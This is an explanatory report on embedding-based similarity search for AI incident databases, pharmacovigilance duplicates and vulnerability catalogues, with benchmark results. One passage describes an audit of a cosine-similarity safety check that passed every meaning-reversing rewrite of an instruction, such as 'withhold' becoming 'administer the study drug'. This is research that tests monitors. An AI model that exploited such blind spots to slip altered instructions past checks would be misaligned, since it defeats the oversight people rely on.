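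Other evidence also suggests that dimensions are not scarce. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites tests of six text encoders on 26 tasks, in which deleting a random half of each embedding's dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%.

Two other kinds of search do much better on LIMIT. A multi-vector model keeps a separate embedding for each token and matches the query's tokens to the document's. After training, the one Wikum and colleagues tested found 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries. Generative retrieval, in which a language model writes an identifier for the document to retrieve, beat every other system tested in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026). But both generative retrieval and BM25 failed on a version of the dataset with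 more ambiguous wording. Incident reports are full of ambiguous wording, so a good score on the original LIMIT is weak evidence that a method would work on them.

### What a cosine score measures

A cosine score also depends on training choices unrelated to meaning, as Steck and colleagues argued in 2024. The toy records from earlier show how this happens. Many networks learn from the sum of the products of matching numbers in the query and document embeddings, without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. Suppose we double the first number in every document's embedding and halve the first number in every query's. The sums stay the same, so training favours neither version.

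Rescaling one dimension of the embeddings can change the cosine between two documents. The report of a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance originally had a cosine of 0.44 with the report of a chatbot that made up court rulings. Doubling the first number in both embeddings lowers this to −0.13, and halving it raises it to 0.78. Panels of similar incidents compare documents with each other, so this problem can affect them. Training directly on cosine similarity removes most of the freedom to rescale, but AllenAI trained Longformer to fill in missing words, which doesn't involve comparing documents.

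Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

Such tests can exaggerate the problem, because reversing a sentence's meaning usually means changing one word, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of them. Frias therefore built a second test in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. He reported the chance that a random paraphrase scored higher than a random reversal, where 50% is guessing. The two best of nine model configurations achieved 79% to 90%, while the configuration used in the audited check was close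 to 50%. Some embeddings therefore reflect a reversal, but a change of wording can easily outweigh it. The test is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and one person wrote and labelled it.

Larger and newer models still have trouble with contradictions. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) took six search collections, added edited documents that negate facts in the originals, and checked how many of the relevant facts, including the negated ones, the top 20 results covered. Average coverage fell by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a recent model from Jina. It fell by about 0.15 for BM25 too, so much of the loss probably comes from having more facts to fit into 20 places. On a second measure, which also rewards putting varied facts near the top, the embedding models lost about 0.14 and BM25 lost 0.08.

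Search can also fail to distinguish who did what to whom. "A robotaxi hit an ambulance" and "an ambulance hit a robotaxi" contain the same words, so BM25 gives them the same score for any query. A neural network processes word order and could separate them, but it has to learn to. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Models did poorly on these pairs until researchers trained them on such examples, but that result is too old to show how current models perform.

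In an incident database, these errors matter most when editors compare causes, such as a car braking for no reason and a car failing to brake. They can help when editors look for duplicates, because a victim's account and the company's denial describe the same event and should match. But poor handling of negation is unlikely to have caused the matches on Incident 951, because it confuses texts that are nearly identical, and a report on chatbot therapists is very different from a report on car crashes.

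### Correcting the scores

If averaging is the cause, the simplest repair is to leave out one division. In the model above, the dot product of an unrelated report and an incident's average is 0.5 however many reports the incident has. Incidents with many reports gain an advantage only when the program divides by the length of the average, which shrinks as reports accumulate. If every report's embedding starts with length 1 and the program skips that division, an unrelated incident scores 0.5 and a relevant one scores 0.5 + 0.2r, so the relevant incident ranks higher with any positive overlap.

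Keeping one embedding per report also avoids the shrinking average. The program would score an incident by its best-matching report, which helps if only one report mentions the detail that matters. The database is small enough to store all the embeddings. But an incident with 22 reports has 22 chances to match by luck. If the model's noise points in random directions across 768 dimensions, the best match among 22 unrelated reports scores about 0.53 instead of 0.50. If the noise varies in only 100 dimensions, the best match scores 0.57, which restores most of the original bias.

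Experiments with images suggest that keeping several embeddings per picture brings a modest gain. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) searched crowded photographs for small objects. It added embeddings of five cropped regions to the one for the whole picture, then blended the best region's score with the overall score. The right picture ranked first in 52.4% of searches, up from 50.3%, but each picture needed six embeddings instead of one.

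A text can be split further, into one embedding per token. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, a single embedding would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while a set of embeddings of moderate total size is enough. On ANDOR, their benchmark based on these cases, single-embedding models did poorly and barely improved with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

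A more general correction for hubs is centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding before the cosines are computed. In the averaging model this removes g, so an unrelated incident scores 0 however many reports it has. The benefit would be smaller with real reports, because they do not share one identical part. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* that methods which rescale the scores have worked better than centring in searches across text, images, video and sound.

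One rescaling method is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau and colleagues proposed in 2018 for translating words. For a query q and a record x, it computes:

CSLS(q, x) = 2 cos(q, x) − r(q) − r(x)

Here r(q) is the average cosine between the query and its k nearest records, and r(x) is the average cosine between the record and its k nearest queries. A hub is close to many queries, so its r(x) is high and more is subtracted from its score. For a given query, r(q) is the same for every record, so it does not affect their ranking.

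As an invented example, suppose a hub scores 0.59 with a query and a relevant incident scores 0.58. The hub's average similarity to its nearest queries is 0.75, and the relevant incident's is 0.65. Leaving out r(q), the hub gets 1.18 − 0.75 = 0.43 and the relevant incident gets 1.16 − 0.65 = 0.51, so the relevant incident now ranks above the hub. In their image searches, Alquwayfili and colleagues got nearly the same results with k set to 5, 10 or 20.

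The method's main drawback is that it needs a set of typical queries. Alquwayfili and colleagues used all their test queries at once, which a public search engine cannot do because its future queries are unknown. Pan and colleagues used old queries instead and found that some corrections made the results worse when those queries differed too much from the records. A panel of similar incidents largely avoids this problem because the incidents are the queries. For 1,200 incidents, the program would need 1.44 million cosines, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds.

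### Reading both texts

The corrections above cannot restore details that the embeddings left out. A reranker can use those details because it reads the query and a candidate document together before scoring the pair. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best embedding model placed less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results.

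Rerankers take a lot of computation because they must process each pair of texts together. Embedding 1,200 incidents takes 1,200 model runs, but reranking every pair would take 719,400. Designers therefore normally use embeddings to make a shortlist and rerank only that. With 20 candidates per incident, reranking takes 24,000 runs.

A reranker can only choose from the shortlist. On the full version of LIMIT, most embedding models left more than 80% of the correct documents out of their top 100, so a reranker given that list could not have recovered them. In the incident database, a reranker would probably have moved the Alexa incident above the Tesla crashes if both were on the shortlist, but it could not have suggested Incident 826 if the search did not cover it. It would also fill every place in the panel unless the designer allowed it to leave some empty.

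Even a model that reads both texts together can still misjudge how they relate. Frias replaced the cosine similarity in the audited safety check with a network that reads two sentences together and judges whether one follows from the other. On the examples he had used to develop the test, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a reversed one 83% of the time. On examples from a separate writing session, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Frias did not test a large general-purpose model such as Gemini for this, and LIMIT's questions are much simpler than deciding whether two incidents had the same cause.

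## Benchmarks of similarity search on incident reports

Researchers have mostly tested whether similarity search can recognise that a new report describes an event the database already covers. Search does this very well on AI incidents. The panel of similar incidents requires search to find a different event that resembles the reported one in a useful way. This is harder, and there is much less evidence on how well search does it.

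### Linking new reports to known incidents

*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, by Diego Russo and three colleagues, contains the most detailed test on the AI Incident Database. They used the database's public backup from 28 October 2024 and removed its "issues", a category for alleged harms that have not yet occurred. This left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

Their program compared each report's title and full text with each incident's title and description, which may be only a sentence long. It removed line breaks, emojis and very common words, then ranked the incidents by their similarity to the report. Russo and colleagues tried seven methods:

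- BM25, which ranks by shared words
- BM25 with extra search queries from a language model called T5
- two cross-encoders, networks that read a report and an incident together before scoring the pair
- three sentence transformers, networks that turn a whole text into one embedding

The five networks were fine-tuned, or trained further, on 2,855 reports from the database. Another 475 reports were used for validation, and the remaining 475 formed the test set.

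Accuracy@K, also called the hit rate, is the share of test reports whose correct incident appears anywhere in the first K results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes the incident's position into account. A report scores 1 if its incident comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if the incident is not on the list. MRR is the average of these scores. If the correct incidents for four reports come first, first, third and nowhere in the top three, accuracy@3 is 75% and MRR is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0) / 4, or 0.58.

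| Method | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 | MRR (top 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% | 0.526 |
| BM25 with T5 queries | 70.4% | 79.0% | 0.637 |
| Better of the two cross-encoders | 66.6% | 83.7% | 0.554 |
| Best sentence transformer, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% | 0.707 |
| Best sentence transformer, titles and text | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.963 |

The other two sentence transformers scored 97.4% and 98.0% in the top three, so the choice among them hardly matters. BM25's score probably understates what word matching can do, because BM25 wasn't trained on the database and a one-sentence description gives it few words to match. Comparing a new article with the full text of old articles would give it many more shared names and places. The cross-encoders' low scores are surprising, since processing both texts together usually helps. But both networks are small, so their scores are weak evidence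 of how well a large language model would do this step.

In the last row, the right incident was in the top three 98.2% of the time and the MRR was 0.963, so it must have come first for between 94% and 95% of reports. The 2022 tool scored about 94% in its own test, using a network that had not been trained to compare documents. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the newer one had more than twice as many reports and represented incidents differently, but a similar score from a much cruder method suggests that this task is easy.

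### How far to trust the 98.2%

The sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 3,805, so the researchers split the data by report, not by incident. They don't mention keeping reports on the same incident together. At most 815 reports can be the only one on their incident, so with a random split, at least 78% of the test reports would have another report on the same incident in the training set. A network could learn in training that articles about bear repellent belong to the Amazon warehouse incident, then be tested on another such article. This is a fair test for incidents the network has trained on, but not for incidents newly added to the database.

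A second experiment suggests that this overlap explains only a small part of the score. Russo and colleagues sorted the training reports by date and trained five networks on increasingly large portions, starting with the oldest reports. The test set stayed the same.

| Training reports | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 571 | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| 1,142 | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,713 | 88.3% | 93.1% |
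| 2,284 | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| 2,855 | 95.3% | 97.5% |

The network trained on only the 571 oldest reports probably had few of the test incidents in its training data, yet it still scored 92.1%. That may be a better guide to performance on new incidents than 98.2%. A test that settles this would need to put each incident's reports either all in the training set or all in the test set.

Accuracy did not improve consistently with more data, contrary to the researchers' conclusion. It dropped at the third step, where the network got about 27 fewer reports right than the previous one. Accuracy in the top ten was the same at the end as at the start. The last network had as many training reports as the one in the main test, but it missed 4.7% of the correct incidents instead of 1.8%. The main result's margin of error, 0.6 percentage points, is too small to explain this gap. Training the same network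 again may give noticeably different results.

The 2022 tool gave odd results for inputs of a few sentences, but in the newer test, reports below the median length did slightly better than longer ones, with an MRR of 0.979 against 0.949. The shortest quarter also did slightly better than the rest. These findings may be compatible, because the median divides ordinary news articles, and an article in the shorter half can still be much longer than a few sentences. The 2022 tool also used a different network. Long articles may be harder to match because they often discuss several events.

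A more serious limitation is that every test report had a correct answer. An editor also receives reports about new events, for which the search should return nothing. Russo and colleagues did not test whether their scores could separate new events from known ones.

### From hit rate to precision

Suppose the database receives 100 submissions, of which 60 concern known incidents and 40 concern new ones. The program shows editors three suggestions for each submission, or 300 in total. A hit rate of 98.2% on the 60 known incidents gives about 59 correct links. The other 241 suggestions are wrong, so precision is just under 20%.

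Better embeddings would barely raise precision, because the list length is fixed and each submission has at most one correct incident. Even a perfect search would reach only 20%.

The figure of 60 known incidents per 100 submissions is invented and may be too low. In the October 2024 backup, only 815 of the 3,805 reports can be the first for their incident, so about 79% joined an existing one. At 79 per 100, precision would be 26%, and with three suggestions per submission it could never exceed a third.

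Showing only the top suggestion would help more than a better network. The right incident comes first about 95% of the time, so about 57 of 100 suggestions would be correct. Precision would rise from 20% to 57%, but editors would miss about two links. The longer list may still be better for an editor who checks every candidate, because dismissing two extra wrong titles takes seconds, while a missed duplicate can distort the database for years. The 40 new events are the greater risk, since each comes with a list of plausible incidents and no sign that they are all wrong.

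### Duplicate reports of drug reactions

Drug safety researchers have measured precision directly on a much larger database. In January 2026, VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization, contained 44 million reports of suspected reactions to medicines and vaccines. Different people may report the same patient's reaction, and the duplicates can make a drug look more dangerous than it is.

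*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson et al., 2026) compares a new duplicate detector with the one VigiBase has used for over a decade. Both detectors compare details such as age, sex, drugs, reactions and dates, rather than embeddings of the full text. They give more weight to matches on rare details, so two reports that share an uncommon drug score higher than two that share paracetamol. Unlike a top-k search, both can return no match for a report.

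To measure precision, the researchers gave each method random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor checked the flagged pairs. The doctor confirmed 41 of the old method's 100 drug pairs. For the new method, the doctor confirmed 54 drug pairs and 92 vaccine pairs.

Precision was low for drugs because true duplicates are extremely rare among random pairs. The new method searched 20.5 billion pairs and flagged 100 as duplicates. It raised a false alarm only once in about 446 million pairs, yet nearly half of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates.

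Finding matching reports is much easier in an AI incident database than in VigiBase because matches are far more common. The 3,805 reports in the October 2024 backup form about 7.2 million pairs, and at least 7,000 of these, or roughly one in 1,000, must concern the same incident. VigiBase's detector found fewer than three true duplicates per billion pairs.

Barrett and colleagues measured recall with lists of confirmed duplicates, mostly from regulators in the United States, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. The new method found between 40% and 86% of the drug duplicates, depending on the list, and the old one found between 24% and 53%. Even a person working from VigiBase could not have recognised every pair, because its anonymised copies lack details that national regulators have.

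The global averages also hid large differences between countries. The researchers ran both methods on all the reports from three countries and had the doctor check 15 flagged pairs for each method.

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Pairs flagged by old method | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Correct in sample of 15, old method | 0 | 0 | 8 |
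| Pairs flagged by new method | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Correct in sample of 15, new method | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The old method judged a drug's rarity by worldwide figures, so if a drug was rare worldwide but common in one country, any two patients there who took it looked like the same patient. The new method uses each country's own figures. Removing the old method's suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports from country A, or 30% of its total. With a sample of only 15, the old method's precision in country A could be as high as about 18%, but most of its flagged pairs would still be wrong.

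An AI incident database could have the same problem within a topic. Two reports that both mention Autopilot and a highway would stand out from the rest of the database, but those words would do little to distinguish them from other reports of Tesla crashes. An overall hit rate would not show whether errors concentrate in such topics, and Russo and colleagues did not break their results down by type of incident.

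Too many false alarms can also make human checks less reliable. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the old method found duplicates that national authorities had missed. In some cases, the authorities' own software had flagged the duplicates, but assessors overwhelmed by false positives had misclassified them.

### The OECD monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does the same kind of matching without an editor for each entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it to inform AI policy. An "incident" has caused harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly cause it.

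OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process it has used since November 2024. The news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events that have AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day, and handles them in four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest from their summaries.
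2. The models classify each article separately from its full content. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label. If none describes an incident or hazard, the monitor drops the event.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the country, using three articles from different outlets.
4. The program finds the ten existing entries whose summaries have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The model o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new entry.

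The last step improves on a plain top-k list because o3-mini can reject all ten candidates. As with a reranker, though, the right match may be missing from the shortlist, for example if the monitor already contains 50 similar stories about deepfake scams.

The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate entries. The fourth step should catch these duplicates, but it may miss some. A story about a lawsuit may read very differently from the first story about the accident, and the monitor writes an entry's summary only when it adds the entry.

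Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, expect split entries to have a real effect on the OECD monitor's counts, because news about an incident often continues for months or years. They also found that the monitor includes stories that are not about single incidents, such as articles on a general pattern or a possible vulnerability. When they wrote, the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. Split entries may account for part of the gap in incident counts, but the databases also differ in their definitions and sources, so the totals can't show how many of the OECD's entries are duplicates.

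Human editors of the AI Incident Database also sometimes combine related events under one title. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count conversations in the database in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The model found two matching entries for 2024, each covering one case. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which it estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite stories, including the American Psychological Association's warning about Character.AI, and these probably account for most of the total. The researchers still consider both databases useful as lower bounds because so many harms go unreported.

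The OECD's methodology gives no error rate for any of the four steps. It also gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor adds each day, about 10 and about 30. The closest available evidence comes from a separate project that uses a language model to classify records in the AI Incident Database. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that in spot-checks, roughly 20% of harm severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT, whose incident tracker uses such a classifier, says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. Rating severity is a finer judgment than deciding whether something is an incident, so the OECD's error rate could well be lower.

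### Finding a different but similar event

Trustible attempts the harder task. It matches companies' AI systems to past incidents by comparing embeddings of statements about each system's purpose. Earlier researchers had annotated the goals of the systems in the database by hand, which took a lot of time and involved guesswork. Trustible uses a language model instead. For an incident, the model writes a plausible statement of purpose that somebody could have written before the system went into use. For a client's system, it writes a summary based on the company's inventory of its AI uses, leaving out details about data handling, controls and review status.

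The summaries are needed because a news story describes a failure and often barely mentions the system's purpose, while a company's inventory describes the purpose and no failure. Kornilova and colleagues compare the method to Hypothetical Document Embeddings, a technique in which a model writes a plausible answer to a question before searching, because answers resemble other answers more than they resemble questions.

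Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misrepresent a system's purpose. The method can also use only what a company includes in its inventory, and companies often keep parts of their documentation confidential. Another risk is that the summaries leave out the failure itself. Two hiring tools have the same purpose even if one discriminated against women and the other leaked applicants' data. A risk officer may want to see both, but an investigator looking for a particular cause would need another search.

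The August 2026 post gives one example of a successful match and no precision, recall or hit rate. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database but did not sponsor the post. The method is sensible, but nobody outside the company can yet tell what share of the incidents it returns are useful.

A test on highway construction comes closest to supplying such a number. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, wanted to show work crews relevant past accidents before they start a job. They used short descriptions of 46 work activities as queries to search 965 accident narratives from US workplace safety records. A narrative counted as relevant if earlier work, which used language models for labelling, had assigned it to the same activity.

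Their main measure was mean average precision (MAP). The average precision for one query is the mean of the precision at each position where a relevant record appears, counting 0 for any relevant record the search never finds. If a query has two relevant records and they come first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. MAP is the mean of these scores over all queries.

The best of five embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, had a MAP of 0.277. Its top ten results contained an average of 23% of the relevant accidents, and its top 100 contained 62%. Recall in the top ten was low partly because the list is short. One activity had 82 relevant accidents, and ten results can cover only 12% of them. The model's MRR of 0.525 is more encouraging, because a relevant accident often appeared near the top and one good example may be enough for a morning safety briefing.

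Average precision varied widely between activities. It was 1.00 for wood chipping and 0.62 for scaffolding, which both involve distinctive equipment. For patching road surfaces it was 0.026, no better than random order. Pipe flushing had only one relevant accident, which must have ranked around 83rd. Smetana and colleagues found that the hardest activities were generic maintenance jobs whose accident reports used much the same vocabulary as those for neighbouring jobs.

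The test may be too strict for some of these jobs. A car that drives through traffic cones endangers any crew on the road, so people patching a surface could learn from an accident that happened during shoulder cutting, but the test would count that accident as a wrong result. This room for disagreement about what counts as relevant also makes the scores hard to compare with the 98.2% for same-event matching, where almost nobody would dispute which incident a report belongs to.

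The same study shows that a model's rank on one task may not carry over to another. Smetana and colleagues also tested how well the models found the passage that answered a question about safety guidance. A language model had written the 6,214 questions, and nobody had checked them by hand. The small open model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first 45% of the time, compared with 33% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which had clearly done best on accidents.

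Hospitals have tried similarity search on medical error reports for years, but the tests have been very small. In *Developing a similarity searching module for patient safety event reporting system*, Kang and Gong (2017) compared three formulas on 366 cases that experts had labelled with terms from a medical safety taxonomy. They used one query, a hospital-acquired infection, and asked three medical experts to judge 20 other cases. The best formula agreed with individual experts 80% to 90% of the time.

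That is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts' final review found only three of the 20 cases relevant. A program that called every case irrelevant would have agreed with the review 85% of the time. The weakest formula agreed with each expert 70% of the time. The researchers made each formula mark as many cases relevant as the expert had, so 70% agreement with an expert who marked three means the formula found none of them. The best formula did give its highest scores to the three relevant cases, but a good result for one query is weak evidence of how it would perform on the other 365 cases.

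Later hospital studies had similar difficulties. *An automated pipeline for analyzing medication event reports in clinical settings* describes a questionnaire, limited to narcotics, with ten target reports. For each target, nurses judged how similar four other reports were to it. According to *A prototype of knowledge-based patient safety event reporting and learning system*, there is no gold standard for how similar two safety events are, and its survey had five respondents.

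Aviation has a long history of incident reporting, but it also offers little as a benchmark. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Encoding Algorithm for Classification and Retrieval of Aviation Safety Reports* that no large public dataset existed for testing text similarity in the field. *Kaona*, by Paradis, Hong and colleagues, describes an experimental search tool for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of safety problems. The tool averages the embeddings of a report's words, giving less weight to words that appear in many reports. As a demonstration, the researchers used it to assemble a newsletter on physiological problems in flight. They left measurements of its accuracy to future work, and NASA's reporting system does not use it.

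## Benchmarks and audits of matching in vulnerability databases

Many vulnerability records include identifiers for the flaw, the affected product and the type of mistake. Text similarity is useful when these identifiers are missing or when two catalogues describe different things.

### The records an analyst has to link

A CVE number only identifies a flaw. An analyst also needs to know which products the flaw affects, what kind of mistake caused it and what an attacker could do with it. Three other catalogues provide standard names for these.

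| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Who links it to a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) | A product, with its vendor and version | Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of weakness, such as a failure to check an input | The organisation that submits the CVE, or the same analysts |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A technique that attackers use | MITRE's analysts, for a small share of CVEs |

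MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK and CWE. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and calls adding these details "enrichment".

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020 (NIST, 2026). On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to enrich every record. According to SecurityWeek, NIST now prioritizes flaws on a government list of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in federal agencies' software, and flaws in software the government classes as critical. It still lists the rest, along with most of its backlog from before March 2026, but has not scheduled them for enrichment.

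*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's disclosures had reached six figures. Even if NIST repeated its 2025 output, it would enrich at most about two in five of them. An analyst who looks up one of the others may find little more than a short description from which to infer the product and weakness. Most of the automated methods below are meant for this situation.

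### From a vulnerability to a weakness type

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, on CVEs from 2022 and 2023. The model chose the right weakness type for 70.9% of the 36,325 usable CVEs from 2024. A much simpler program using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored 67.2%. Without the extra training, the language model scored 25.7% on a sample of 2,000.

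Word counts do well here because descriptions of common weaknesses often name the weakness. Rare types are much harder to identify. About 3,000 of the test CVEs had a type outside the 100 most common in the training data. The word-counting program could not output any of those types, and the language model classified only 7% of those CVEs correctly.

Splitting the data by date made the test stricter. V2W-BERT, an earlier system, had a reported accuracy of 94% to 97%, but Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, points out that its random split put very similar CVEs in both the training and test sets. The main test in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* had the same weakness.

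Some apparent errors are faults in the reference labels. Mosievskiy had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign weakness types to 244,866 CVEs that already had one in the NVD. Claude's label matched the NVD's exactly for 73.1% of them, and for 84.5% if a general type and one of its subtypes counted as a match. In a sample of 100 disagreements, Mosievskiy judged Claude's label clearly better in 72 cases and the NVD's in three. These counts probably overstate Claude's advantage, because Mosievskiy was not a specialist and read Claude's reasoning while deciding.

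Mosievskiy's classifier scored 75.6% on an outside test that used the NVD's labels. Counting a more general or more specific type as a match raised the score to 86.5%, so nearly half of the classifier's errors were differences in how specific the label was. An analyst loses no information when the classifier gives "heap buffer overflow" and the reference label is "out-of-bounds write".

All of these programs are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and choose from a fixed list. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) instead tested semantic search over the weakness catalogue. It used 119 programming tasks as queries, to warn a code-writing model about mistakes it might make.

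| Search method | Right weakness in the top five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original records | 47.1% |
| The same, with reranking | 67.2% |
| Embeddings of rewritten records and queries | 75.6% |
| The same, with reranking | 89.1% |

Rewriting helped because a programming task and a catalogue of mistakes use different vocabularies, the same problem Trustible tried to solve with its statements of purpose. For four of the 13 tasks that still failed, the search returned a different weakness that was relevant to the task's security tests, so the true rate of useful results was slightly higher than 89.1%.

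### From a vulnerability to an attacker's technique

Linking a CVE to an ATT&CK technique is harder, because a CVE describes a flaw and a technique describes what an attacker does with it. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) compared two ways of making the link, using 1,207 CVEs that MITRE's analysts had mapped by hand. They trained a classifier on 1,086 of these and kept 121 for testing. The second method needed no training. It embedded the descriptions of the CVEs and techniques, then ranked the techniques by cosine similarity to each CVE.

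| Method | Correct techniques in top 5 | Correct techniques in top 10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 32.2% | 49.1% | 0.397 |
| Trained classifier | 68.6% | 84.2% | 0.620 |

Both methods chose from 57 techniques, so five picked at random would include about 9% of the correct ones. Cosine similarity did much better than chance, but its top five missed two-thirds of what the analysts had found. The embedding model, MiniLM, is small and general-purpose, and a newer one might narrow the gap.

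The classifier's score is imprecise. Three runs with identical settings put 63.6%, 68.3% and 68.5% of the correct techniques in the top five. Each run saved 40 versions of the classifier and reported the one that did best on the small test set, which favored versions that scored well by chance. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected this, the average was 67.3%, still about twice the score for cosine similarity.

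Other studies also find that similarity search does poorly on this task. Høst, Lison and Moonen (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs*, gave GPT-4o-mini MITRE's mapping rules and worked examples. The model's top five suggestions contained 62% of the correct techniques, compared with 24% for SMET, an earlier system built on embeddings. SMET's developers had reported 67.7% on their own data, according to *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026), so a score on one collection of CVEs is evidently a poor guide to performance on another.

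In a student project, Radaideh and Khreis also compared embeddings with word matching. On 45 CVEs, MiniLM placed a correct technique in the top five 44% of the time, compared with 7% for TF-IDF. The gap was much smaller for weakness types, where word counts did nearly as well as embeddings. Descriptions of flaws and of attackers' behaviour share few words, so a keyword search has little to match. MiniLM also beat two models trained on security text, so specialist training doesn't guarantee better matches.

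Høst and colleagues checked eight of their system's results by hand and found five correct and three with errors, including one that assigned a correct technique to the wrong stage of the attack. In another case, the system suggested plausible consequences that were missing from the reference labels, so the scoring counted them as mistakes. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (Othman, 2026) reports a similar problem with matching in the opposite direction, from attacks to CVEs. Manual checks of the suggestions found many valid links that were missing from MITRE's catalogues. Measured precision on this task is therefore probably too low, though nobody has shown by how much.

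Exact links between catalogues can also produce spurious matches. A popular shortcut uses official tables to map a CVE's weakness type to attack patterns, and those patterns to ATT&CK techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy checked its output for 39,156 CVEs from 2024. It assigned a technique to 88.3% of them, but one technique, tampering with the path a computer searches for programs, appeared on 53% of those. That technique behaves like a hub, although the method uses no embeddings. A broad weakness type connects to dozens of attack patterns, each with its own techniques. The tables linked one cross-site scripting flaw to 48 patterns and, through them, to unrelated techniques.

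The classifier now runs on Luxembourg's public copy of Vulnerability-Lookup. Every vulnerability page has a tab of suggested techniques, with a banner saying that AI generated them and no analyst has verified them.

### Wrong products and wrong versions

A dependency scanner compares a list of the software's components with records of vulnerable products, mostly by name and version number. Its errors therefore show how far an analyst can trust structured fields, the main alternative to semantic search, but they are not evidence about embeddings.

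In *VulCPE*, Jiang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared the vendor names in the NVD's product data with those in CVEdetails, another catalogue. They counted 50% of the NVD names and 46% of the CVEdetails names as inconsistent, but almost all of the inconsistencies were differences in formatting, and about two-thirds of those were only differences in capitalization. Only four groups of names involved spelling errors.

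The remaining cases need more judgment. *Beyond Smart Homes* (2026) used approximate text matching to combine "philips" with "phillips", but needed a language model to recognise "BD" as Becton Dickinson. The paper warns that matching product names across all vendors could merge different devices with similar names. An analyst would then see one company's flaws listed against another company's device.

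A correct product name may not be enough to establish a match. Jiang and colleagues found that about 15% of NVD entries with product data apply only in particular configurations, such as when an application runs on a certain operating system. A tool that checks only the application's name will raise false alarms on every other system. Their own tool accounts for configurations, but its precision was only 0.766, so almost a quarter of its results were wrong.

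Version data causes further disagreements. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found significant inconsistencies between the affected versions in CVE summaries and those in the NVD. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) explains how two scanners using the same advisory can still disagree. If the advisory covers all versions before 1.4.0, some tools include the test release 1.4.0-alpha.1 and others ignore it.

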